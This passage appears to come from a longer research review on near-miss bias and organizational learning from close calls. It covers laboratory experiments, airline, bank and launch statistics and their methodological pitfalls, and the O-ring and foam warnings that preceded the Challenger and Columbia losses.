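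In the 2015 hurricane experiment, Dillon and Tinsley tested two possible reasons why people who had escaped a hazard without obvious signs of damage took less protective action. Risk propensity, a person's general willingness to take risks, stayed the same whichever story people read, so it could not explain the difference. General optimism did change, and was higher among people who had escaped without obvious damage. Near misses seem to make people expect things to go well without changing their appetite for risk. Urging people to be less reckless would probably be ineffective, because they do not feel reckless.

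The evidence that harmless near misses make people less inclined to protect themselves is stronger than the evidence that optimism is the reason. The researchers assigned the near misses at random, but they could only measure the optimism that followed. Something else in the story about a harmless near miss may have raised people's optimism and, separately, made them less inclined to protect themselves.

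In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (2021), Samuel Kirshner, who works outside the Georgetown group, attributes risky decisions after near misses to a different mechanism, base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how often something happens in general. For example, a homeowner may know that storms of a certain strength damage a third of the houses in their path, but give more weight to his own house having escaped. According to construal level theory, people can think about an event abstractly or in concrete detail. Those who think concretely give more weight to the individual case, so they should be more prone to base-rate neglect. Kirshner examined this idea in four studies.

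The prediction seems to conflict with Dillon's view that details of the harm an event could have done push people towards the vulnerable reading, but both could be right if different kinds of detail have different effects. Details of the escape, such as the dry living room and the intact roof, would encourage people to forget the base rate, while details of the possible damage would remind them of it.

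People also differ in their tendency to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures this tendency. Its developers tested 21 items on 298 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 10. The scores predicted how respondents reacted to a near-miss disaster scenario. If the same analyst always reviews near-miss reports, that person's tendency may therefore influence the organization's conclusions.

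### Messages that help people notice near misses

*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and NASA managers. The studies used primes, which are cues that bring an idea to mind before the main task. Participants who had received primes about accountability, the significance of the project and aversion to risk judged near misses more critically.

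Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, combined laboratory experiments with an analysis of NASA's database of anomaly reports from unmanned missions. In the NASA data, staff reported near misses more often when the organization had a stronger safety climate, meaning that staff could see that safety mattered there, and when the project had higher stakes. Each factor raised reporting separately, and the two also interacted. In the laboratory, each factor made participants more likely to tell a near miss from a success. The researchers propose that a safety climate directs attention to the process behind a good outcome, which people otherwise tend not to examine.

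The records and the experiments each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A high-stakes mission may have more engineers, better instruments or more near misses, any of which would produce more reports even if nobody had become more alert. The experiments avoid these problems because everyone reads about the same event. But their participants have no launch date to meet and no colleague to embarrass, pressures that the NASA staff who filed the anomaly reports did face. Both kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, which makes this the best-supported remedy among the experiments.

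If high stakes make people look more carefully at important projects, they look less carefully at routine ones, where many near misses will occur. A valve that nearly fails on a minor mission may be the same model as the valve on a major one. Managers who want to learn from the minor mission have to ask its staff to look more closely than they would unprompted.

Participants in an experiment also have no history with the manager whose message they read. In *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, a Brigham Young University news release, Madsen said that a company that wants attention to safety needs "not just talking about it, but backing it up", because employees are good at picking up what managers really value. Employees who have repeatedly watched their managers choose the schedule over safety may ignore another speech about safety, and a one-session experiment cannot detect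 this.

In the second experiment of their 2015 study, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether another kind of message, about the risk of the hazard itself, could offset near-miss information. The rover studies suggest this approach may have limits, because participants' feeling of danger had fallen in those studies, but not necessarily their numerical estimate of the risk. In an article on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk site run by the United Nations, Dillon similarly writes that people with different near-miss experiences will evaluate the same facts about a hazard's cost and probability differently.

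### Near misses on a roulette wheel

The most careful challenge to these findings comes from an economics experiment. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) had 160 people play 18 rounds of a game at a laboratory in Essen. In each round a wheel with 18 fields spun on the screen, and anyone without insurance lost 18 units of the experimental currency if it stopped on the one black field. The expected loss without insurance was therefore one unit a round, which is also the fair price of the insurance. A near loss occurred when the wheel stopped on either field next to the black one. At the end, the experimenters paid participants in euros according to the result of one randomly drawn round, and participants earned about €20 on average.

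A near miss in roulette, when the wheel stops beside the black field, gives players no new information about the risk, because the odds stay the same and every player knows them. If near misses reassure people regardless of the evidence, players should offer less for insurance in the round after one.

The experimenters set prices in three ways. Some participants privately stated the highest price at which they would buy the insurance, or the lowest at which they would sell it, and a random draw fixed the actual price. Because participants could not influence the draw, their best strategy was to state what the insurance was really worth to them. A second set did the same but saw the prices others in their group had stated. In the third treatment, buyers and sellers traded in a real market. The table gives the estimated change in stated prices after a near loss, in units of the experimental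 currency, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Private price (32 people) | Private price, others' prices visible (64 people) | Market (64 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | −0.149 (0.114) | +0.168 (0.118) | +0.233 (0.095) |
| Sellers | +0.084 (0.084) | +0.044 (0.052) | +0.137 (0.075) |

Near-miss bias would appear as lower prices after a near loss. Heinrich and colleagues found no significant change in either treatment with private prices. In the market, buyers raised their bids after a near loss and sellers raised their asking prices, though the result for sellers was less clear, so both groups became more cautious. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty about what other traders would do. A trader who suspects that a near loss will alarm others may bid more without being alarmed.

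These results contradict Dillon and Tinsley less strongly than they first appear to. Only 16 buyers set prices in complete privacy. Their bids fell by an estimated 0.149, in the direction of near-miss bias, and the standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of nearly a fifth in their typical bid to a small rise. The experimenters also used only two sequences of spins, and each participant saw about two near losses, so the findings depend on a few moments in the game.

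The position of the near loss may also matter. Heinrich and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wu and colleagues (2017), who found that players became more risk-averse when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less risk-averse when it stopped just after it. Most near losses in Essen resembled the first kind. A wheel that stops just short of the losing field looks like a loss that almost happened, while one that has just passed it looks like a loss the player has escaped. This fits the distinction Tinsley and colleagues draw, though Heinrich and colleagues call it speculative whether their own players saw the spins that way.

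Heinrich and colleagues describe the earlier work as hypothetical and based on vignettes. That is mostly fair, but the screenshots from 2008 include a description of payoffs to students, so the rover task gave at least some participants a reason to care about the result. Money is therefore unlikely to fully explain the difference between the two sets of findings. Most of the vignettes also involve a hazard whose danger people must partly judge for themselves, and the wheel does not.

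### After real storms

Hurricanes that change course expose more people to a near miss than any laboratory experiment can. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues telephoned 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida between August 29 and September 2, 2019, while forecasters expected Dorian to strike the state. It never made landfall there. Several months later, the researchers questioned 255 of the same people again and found that they worried less about flooding than during the threat.

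Near-miss bias would produce this result, but so would ordinary relief. People worry more when a Category 5 hurricane is approaching than when it has gone, and the researchers had no measurement of worry from before Dorian formed. To detect the bias, they would need to show that worry fell below its earlier normal level, or below that of similar people whom the storm never threatened. The sample was also unusual. Only 12% of those contacted took part in the first survey, and 49% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 24% of the coastal population.

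House prices suggest the opposite response. *Risky Business*, a working paper on home sales in Miami-Dade County, examines two hurricanes that narrowly missed the area after an unusually calm period. Prices in hurricane evacuation zones fell by 3% to 13% after the first near miss, and fell further later. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma, reviewing earlier research on flood risk, describe a study in which homes in the flood zones of a near-miss county lost 19% of their value relative to homes elsewhere in the county. On average, these buyers seem to have treated the near misses as signs of vulnerability. After a long calm, a near miss gives buyers new information about how often hurricanes come, and those who pay less are responding to it. Unlike people reading a vignette, buyers also have hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake and time to think.

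Evidence on precautions is mixed too. Heinrich and colleagues cite field data from the 1970s, in which Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that people who escaped flood damage by luck let their insurance lapse. That looks like near-miss bias, although some of these households may have bought the insurance in a panic after an earlier flood and then corrected the mistake. Dillon's PreventionWeb article mentions Dow and Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996, which found no "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because an earlier one came to nothing. The field studies measure different things (worry, prices, insurance and evacuation), so one interpretation is unlikely to fit them all.

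### One research group and one decision at a time

Much of the evidence comes from Dillon and Tinsley's work together. The curriculum vitae of Dillon, who also uses the surname Dillon-Merrill, lists nine journal articles from 2005 to 2016 with near misses in the title, including the airline study, and Tinsley co-wrote all nine. The same researchers mostly wrote the vignettes, chose the outcome measures and named the two readings. They found the effect with spacecraft, hurricanes and oil rigs, so it is not limited to one subject, but the evidence would be more convincing if other people had designed some of the tests.

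A few studies have tested the original findings, with varying degrees of independence. Heinrich and colleagues list a 2013 vignette study of cyber-attacks by Rosoff, Cui and John among the work that reports similar reactions. That study is only partly independent, since Rosoff and John had worked with Dillon on near misses and tornado warnings the year before. Kirshner's studies are more independent, and the Essen experiment and the Florida survey are the most independent, but neither of those two repeats an original vignette with a larger sample. Repeating the manager ratings or the insurance decision exactly would be inexpensive and would settle how large the effect is.

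The term "near-miss effect" can cause confusion because gambling researchers use it for the idea that almost winning makes people play longer. In a University of Alberta thesis, Yong found no evidence for this effect in several experiments and concluded that it is unlikely to be real. These results concern near wins, so they do not count against Dillon and Tinsley's findings.

The vignettes have another limitation that larger samples would not fix. Each participant usually reads one story and decides alone, whereas shuttle managers and hospital boards meet repeatedly, know each other's views and live with the results of earlier decisions. Repetition could strengthen the bias, if every uneventful month adds reassurance, or weaken it, if an accident elsewhere reminds people what could happen. Dillon names group decisions as the next subject for research, and asks which interpretation would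 dominate if some members of a group had been through resilient near misses and others through vulnerable ones. The answer matters for Beck and Plowman's advice to collect interpretations from many colleagues, which will help only if the people who saw the near miss as a disaster that almost happened can persuade the rest.

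## Statistical studies of whether firms learn from near misses

Researchers use the records of whole industries to study whether organizations become safer over years of close calls. They track each firm's accidents or failures over several years and check whether its results improved after particular kinds of experience. The most direct evidence on near misses comes from US airlines.

### Airlines and the near misses that look harmless

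Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analyzed records from 1990 to 2007. They studied 64 US commercial airlines, according to Brigham Young University's news release, *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016). The events came from an accident and incident database kept by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, so the FAA's definitions determined what could count as a near miss. *How Airlines Decide What Counts as a Near Miss* (2016) notes that these definitions include bird strikes, which usually do no dangerous damage.

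The researchers separated near misses with obvious signs of danger from those without. In practice, a near miss looked dangerous if it belonged to a recognized category and people knew that the category had caused accidents before, as Georgetown University explains. Fire on board and ice on the wings are examples. The news release lists five kinds of near miss that looked benign:

- a member of the flight crew becomes incapacitated
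- cockpit displays have software or mechanical problems
- the crew handles the aircraft poorly while slowing down after touchdown
- taxiways are congested
- warnings turn out to be a nuisance or a false alarm

To test for learning, the researchers used fixed-effects Poisson regression. A Poisson regression is a standard method for counts of rare events, and "fixed effects" means that each airline has its own baseline, so that the analysis compares an airline mainly with itself at other times. In simplified form, such a model looks like this:

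log(expected events) = airline's baseline + a × past accidents + b × past near misses that looked dangerous + c × past near misses that looked benign + other factors

A negative coefficient means that the airline did better after more experience of that kind. If b were −0.05, each additional dangerous-looking near miss would reduce the expected number of later events by about 5%. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses that looked dangerous, but found no improvement after near misses that looked benign.

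This pattern resembles the laboratory results, in which people took more precautions when a story made the possible harm plain. If airlines respond only to categories that have already caused accidents, near misses can remind them of known dangers but can't help them learn about new ones, which Madsen and colleagues regard as the missed opportunity.

The airlines may have been right to ignore some of these events, though. A false alarm had no real chance of ending in serious harm, so it isn't a near miss in the usual sense, even if frequent false alarms teach crews to distrust the real ones. An incapacitated pilot is more serious, but airliners carry a second pilot for that reason, and a safe landing is evidence that the barrier worked. When braking is poor on a long runway, the safe outcome owes more to luck, as it does in a normalized "slam dunk" approach. A single result for all five categories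 could therefore hide learning in one of them, or an unmet need for it. Regulation may also explain part of the difference, because regulators are more likely to order repairs after a fire than after a display fault, and the airlines would then improve whether or not they had learned anything themselves.

In *How Airlines Decide What Counts as a Near Miss*, Dillon says that near misses work best as an infrequent alarm, because people start to ignore events that are too common. She told The Daily Universe, in *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety*, that the study had not revealed a large hole in airlines' safety procedures.

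### Airlines with varied and repetitive mistakes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied whether the causes of past events affect how much US airlines learn. Their data covered 310 airlines from 1983 to 1997 and 1,346 events recorded by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. They measured learning as a fall in accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. For each airline they looked at the previous three years, weighting the most recent year most heavily.

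They sorted the causes of each event into 23 categories and calculated how varied those causes were. In a simple case, a flight attendant was badly hurt because they were standing during turbulence despite the pilot's warning. A Southwest accident in 1997 was more varied, with six causes, including birds in an engine, an improperly rejected takeoff and a flight attendant who ordered an evacuation without telling the captain.

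Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more past events had slightly fewer later ones. Each additional past event was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4. The variety of an airline's past events mattered more, with a one-standard-deviation increase associated with about 1.7 fewer later events per 100,000 departures. Once they accounted for variety, the number of past events no longer had a statistically significant effect. Repeating a mistake helped airlines avoid that mistake later only when it was the sole cause of the event.

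Specialist airlines, which fly one or a few types of aircraft, gained most from variety in their own events. The major carriers learned little from such variety and seem to have relied on industry-wide experience.

Haunschild and Sullivan also analyzed accidents and incidents separately. Airlines with more past incidents had fewer later incidents, which could mean that they learned from close calls. But each analysis related past events only to later events of the same kind, so neither establishes whether experience with incidents prevents accidents.

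### Banks, rockets and railroads

A bank's equivalent of a near miss is coming close to collapse and recovering. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether US commercial banks learned from the failures and near-failures of other banks and of thrifts (savings institutions), using survival as the measure of learning. Experience from the same local market helped banks survive more than experience from elsewhere.

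If banks are more likely to survive after a neighboring bank gets into trouble, one explanation is that they learn from it, since they can see what went wrong and may lend to the same kinds of customers. Another is that a failed bank leaves its customers to its local rivals, which would make them more likely to survive even if they learned nothing. Near-failures are better evidence of learning, because a bank that recovers is still a competitor.

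Kim, Kim and Miner (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, studied banks' own successes and recoveries. Both could help a bank survive, but only once it had accumulated enough of that experience. This gives some reason to doubt that a single escape from failure teaches an organization much.

Space launch failures are public and hard to conceal. *Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined the worldwide orbital launch industry from 1957 to 2004 and measured learning by whether later launches succeeded. It found that organizations learned more effectively from failures than from successes. Knowledge gained from success also faded faster than knowledge gained from failure, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

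Organizations likely learn more from failures than from successes partly because failures prompt much more thorough inquiries. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, recounts that after the loss of Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. The foam strikes on earlier flights had led to no inquiry on that scale. A launch that nearly fails counts as a success in a study of this kind, so organizations may learn little from success partly because they leave near misses unexamined.

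Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001, using accident costs as their measure. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, the rate it could be expected to aim for. Railroads near that level learned more from their own operations and accidents, while those well above or below it learned more from the experience of other railroads.

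### Where the findings conflict

The launch study suggests that organizations learn more from failure than from success, while the banking research suggests that success can help too. In the railroad study, the value of a firm's own experience depends on how well the firm is doing. Findings on severity also differ. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with more severe past events had higher event rates afterwards, but the relationship was reversed among specialist airlines.

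Some of these differences arise because researchers measured survival, launch success, accident costs or event rates, and a firm can improve one of these without the others. A bank that nearly fails also learns about it from its accounts, regulator or depositors, so it is unlikely to mistake that year for an ordinary one, whereas an airline can easily mistake a near miss for an ordinary flight. The bank and airline findings are therefore consistent if firms learn only from near-failures they recognize.

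Statistical studies commonly find that organizations learn from failure. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, contrast these results with fieldwork by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their nurses met every day. Edmondson also asked executives what share of their organizations' failures deserved blame. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said that their organizations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Bennett and Snyder suspect that some of the learning in the statistical studies isn't real.

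### How better reporting can look like worse safety

Uneven reporting distorts comparisons over time as well as between sites. Suppose an airline has 100 near misses one year and staff report 20. The next year it has 60, but a campaign persuades staff to report half of them, or 30. Near misses have fallen by 40%, but the number reported has risen by 50%.

Changes in national incident counts can reflect changes in reporting as well as in safety. Haunschild and Sullivan note that reported incidents rose substantially after the FAA introduced a computerized surveillance system in 1984. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times finding that near misses reported voluntarily by aviation staff to a NASA database more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether safety had worsened or reporting had increased. According to InvestigateWest, a nonprofit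 newsroom, the FAA has said it would not otherwise know about 95% of the incidents revealed through this database and a related airline system. NASA and the FAA maintain that the reports cannot support formal statistical conclusions.

Reporting can also distort a regression in the opposite direction. If an airline's new safety director encourages reports and also improves maintenance, reports will rise and accidents will later fall. An analyst could conclude that the airline learned from its near misses, even though the director caused both changes. Fixed effects remove permanent differences in openness between airlines, but not a change like this within one airline.

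Accidents are a more reliable measure of results because they are hard to conceal. Haunschild and Sullivan analyzed them separately partly for this reason and still found a benefit from varied causes.

### How chance can look like learning

Another problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose many identical airlines each average two events a year and learn nothing from them. By chance, about one in seven will have four or more events in a given year. These airlines will average about 4.5 events that year and 2 the next, a drop of more than half that looks like learning. Airlines with no events will rise to an average of 2 the next year, as if success had made them complacent. Chance alone would therefore produce both patterns predicted by the theory that firms learn from failure and become complacent after success.

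Small airlines are especially prone to this because a single event changes their rates so much. The highest annual rate in Haunschild and Sullivan's data was about 117 events per 100,000 departures. An airline with only 850 departures would reach that rate with one event, and its rate would very probably be much lower the next year.

Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether regression to the mean explained their finding that airlines repeated a mistake less often after making it. They rejected this explanation because the finding held only for events with a single cause, whereas regression to the mean should affect events of every kind. That is a reasonable defense of this finding, but regression to the mean could still explain the general fall in events after a bad spell.

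Bennett and Snyder identify a different problem, which arises when researchers predict failure from running totals of past successes and failures. The eight hypothetical launches below illustrate it.

| Launch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | success | success | success | failure | success | success | success | failure |
| Earlier successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
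| Earlier failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One launch in four fails in both halves of the table, so the failure rate does not change. But among launches with the same number of earlier failures, the failure always comes last, when the number of earlier successes is highest. Fitting the usual straight-line equation to these numbers therefore gives the absurd result that each past success raises the chance of failure by 30 percentage points and each past failure lowers it by 90. This effect comes from the order of the counting, and Bennett and Snyder call it the induced slope.

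Running totals also keep every past fluctuation forever, which economists call the unit root problem. Ordinary significance tests assume that old fluctuations fade, so they produce far too many significant results when the fluctuations persist.

To test the standard method for detecting learning from failure, Bennett and Snyder generated random sequences of 1,000 operations, each with a 1% chance of failure and no learning. In one sequence, the method estimated that each past failure reduced the chance of failure by about 3 percentage points, even though that chance was only 1%. Across 1,000 such sequences, most of the results looked statistically significant. They then tried a method that examines only the next few operations after each failure. It detected no learning in the random data, but did detect learning in data they had simulated to include it. When they applied this method to real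 liver transplants, they found little evidence that surgeons learned from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another more likely.

Bennett and Snyder list the airline study by Haunschild and Sullivan, the launch study and the railroad study among those with similar designs. They did not replicate any of the three, and they accept that additional controls could reduce the problem. The launch study seems the most likely to be affected, because it relates launch failures to cumulative failures and successes. Haunschild and Sullivan's three-year window is safer than a running total because old events drop out of it.

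The 2016 airline study is not on the list. Its result for accidents could be vulnerable to the induced slope, depending on how the researchers counted past accidents. Its result for near misses is less vulnerable, because the induced slope arises when the same events are both the outcome and the running total. Bad spells are still a problem. If poor maintenance causes both fires and accidents for a year and the airline then fixes it for some other reason, the airline will seem to have learned from the fires. Events that have never led to accidents, such as a congested taxiway, would not show this pattern.

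### Do near misses and disasters have the same causes?

Learning from near misses can prevent disasters only if the two have causes in common. Much of the belief that they do comes from Herbert W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one a major injury. Safety managers drew this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing accidents without injury would reduce major injuries in proportion.

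Critics have disputed both Heinrich's figures and his conclusion. Fred Manuele, an American safety engineer, pointed out that Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check the calculation. The ratio also depends on what people count. Haunschild and Sullivan report that the nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year, or about 6 incidents per accident. Madsen cites research in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights. Haunschild and Sullivan report one fatal accident in about three million flights, so there would be about two million flights with errors for every fatal accident.

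A more basic objection is that a ratio between two totals does not mean that one causes the other. Suppose a factory has 1,000 slips a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death, and 10 electrical faults, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The expected deaths per year are 0.1 from slips and 0.5 from electrical faults. Halving the slips would cut total events by about half but expected deaths by only 8%. Eliminating the electrical faults would cut total events by 1% and expected deaths by 83%. Heinrich's wording, "of the same kind", excludes this mixture, but a manager who watches one total for the whole site will miss the difference in risk.

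Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf argued in a 2004 paper that people had confused the ratio with the common-cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and accidents have the same pattern of causes. The hypothesis can be true even if the ratio varies from one hazard to another. They tested it on the UK railways by comparing the causes of events that ended in injury or death, events that ended in damage, and near misses. Only 3 of 21 types of cause made up significantly different shares of the three groups, which they called qualified support for the hypothesis.

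Three significant differences in 21 tests is not many, since about one would be expected by chance. But tests can miss real differences when there are few events, and a comparison of near misses with deaths and injuries may not apply to disasters that kill dozens of people. Even if near misses and accidents have similar causes, an organization with more near misses won't necessarily have more accidents. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large US airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more nonfatal events had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. But fatal crashes are so rare that a few can determine such a result, and airlines that report more events may also be more careful.

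Near misses are sometimes much more clearly connected to a later accident. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. NPR's *FAA data shows 30 near-misses at Reagan Airport* (2025) found that military aircraft were often involved in the near-midair collisions pilots had reported around the airport. These reports concerned the same hazard as the crash, so they were more informative than a national total could be. But the pattern is easier to find after a crash, when people know which reports to read, and other airports may have similar clusters that never lead to a crash.

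If frequent small events do not predict rare large ones, a falling count of near misses does not mean that disaster is less likely, and a campaign to reduce the count could divert money from controlling the hazards most likely to kill. Organizations would do better to sort near misses by the worst harm that could realistically have followed and by how many barriers remained to prevent it. An airline could then reasonably ignore most false alarms, but not a category of event just because it had never caused an accident, since that is true of every new hazard before its first accident.

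Events that look unrelated may also be worth comparing. An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace the engine drive covers after a repair, and both engines lost oil in flight. A list of causes would put these accidents under different headings, but the airline looked further because they were so different, and found that the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep flights on time.

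## Disasters that followed survived warnings

Official inquiries can show what managers were thinking when they decided to carry on after a close call, because investigators read the memos and question the people who wrote them. Statistical studies that compare hundreds of airlines or launches can't show this. Three of the cases in this section ended in disaster. In another, US nuclear forces received false warnings of attack and no war followed.

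### Challenger and the acceptable amount of damage

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built from steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint against the burning gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *An Accident Rooted in History*, traced the joint problem to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened under load instead of closing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design in writing, but Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, thought it was sound.

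On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring, the one meant to do the sealing, to a depth of 0.053 inches. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. In February 1984, flight 41-B returned with two more eroded rings, and this time the engineers calculated how much erosion they could accept.

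Engineers calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from an O-ring. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing still held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall therefore recorded that erosion was not a reason to hold back launches. NASA approved later flights on this safety margin of 0.005 inches, a little over 5%.

Officials also claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion on one cold flight had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. He also found that the erosion model was a curve fitted to widely scattered data, with some points twice as high as the curve. If the 0.090-inch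 maximum was equally uncertain, the true maximum could have been 0.180 inches.

On Flight 51-B, in April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup ring behind it also eroded. This showed how weak the calculation was, because the model had assumed that the primary ring would seal. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolves the problem or justifies going ahead. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed the constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row. He blamed a prelaunch leak test whose pressure was too low to reveal a bad seal, and the remedy was to raise the pressure. But NASA and Thiokol knew that higher test pressures blew holes in the putty protecting the rings, which let in the gas that eroded them. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose, the share of flights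 with damage there went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

Another warning came from Flight 51-C, which launched in January 1985 with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas blew past several primary rings. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

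On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted freezing weather for Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but their management reversed the recommendation. During the discussions, managers compared only the flights that had suffered O-ring damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission that investigated the disaster also included the flights without damage and found that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

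| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. The commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, which exaggerates the result somewhat, but the managers had the same data and had looked only at the middle column. Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F. A seal in the right booster failed, and the seven people on board died.

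The 24 earlier flights were weak evidence of safety. Managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Even at the engineers' figure, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%, so the record gave little reason to prefer either estimate. The damaged rings were stronger evidence against the managers' figure, because a system with a 1 in 100,000 risk should almost never show such a sign of trouble.

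### The Rogers Commission and Diane Vaughan

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the presidential Rogers Commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and neither told senior officials nor acted promptly. Vaughan, whose idea of normalization of deviance came from this case, disagreed about what the managers had understood. She concluded that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book of the same name. In her account, each repair seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. She told Discover, for its *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, that NASA staff came to believe a flight would be safe if they followed every procedure.

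Much of the commission's own evidence supports her. Mulloy and two other Marshall officials thought the backup ring would work except in rare combinations of part sizes, although NASA had formally stopped counting it as a backup in 1982. Even Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly, who argued hard against the launch, testified that bench tests had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. The commission reprints his testimony in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*.

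The claim that nobody broke the rules is too strong. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle program's managers, and Marshall did not report this one. Neither the program manager nor the associate administrator who ran the final review knew of the constraint or its waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the erosion problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy called this entry an error, but because of it, nobody raised the constraint at the final review.

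Breaking a reporting rule is different from knowingly risking a crew, so Vaughan may still be right about the managers' motives. NASA could solve the problem by replacing the managers if they were reckless, but if reasonable people came to accept the damage step by step, their replacements would probably do the same with some other fault.

### Columbia and foam as a maintenance problem

NASA's loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, is some evidence for Vaughan's account, because both the managers and the faulty part had changed since the first loss. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle's large external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam, and the design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris. The tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Debris hit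 Columbia on the first shuttle mission, in 1981, and technicians had to replace about 300 tiles. Photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable images.

In December 1988 the shuttle Atlantis came close to disaster. Material from a booster struck it during launch and knocked off a tile, exposing the metal skin to the heat of re-entry. By luck, that spot lay over a thick aluminum plate that engineers had installed to carry an antenna. The mission's commander later told the board that without the plate, gas might have burned through. NASA closed the case because it was changing the booster material that had come off.

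Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a hand-sculpted wedge where the shuttle attached to the tank. When NASA noticed that a ramp had lost foam, it declared an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. After the first such loss, in 1983, NASA closed the anomaly by repairing the damaged tiles, without fixing the cause. Over the following years, staff began to describe foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within past experience, and as a maintenance issue between flights.

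On October 7, 2002, STS-112 lost a piece of ramp foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly. Managers instead gave the tank's project office an "action" to find the cause by December 5, although the next mission was to launch on November 10. They later moved the deadline until after the mission after that, Columbia's STS-107. The accident investigation board thought the schedule had influenced them. A delay would have kept the space station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit and put back a major construction milestone.

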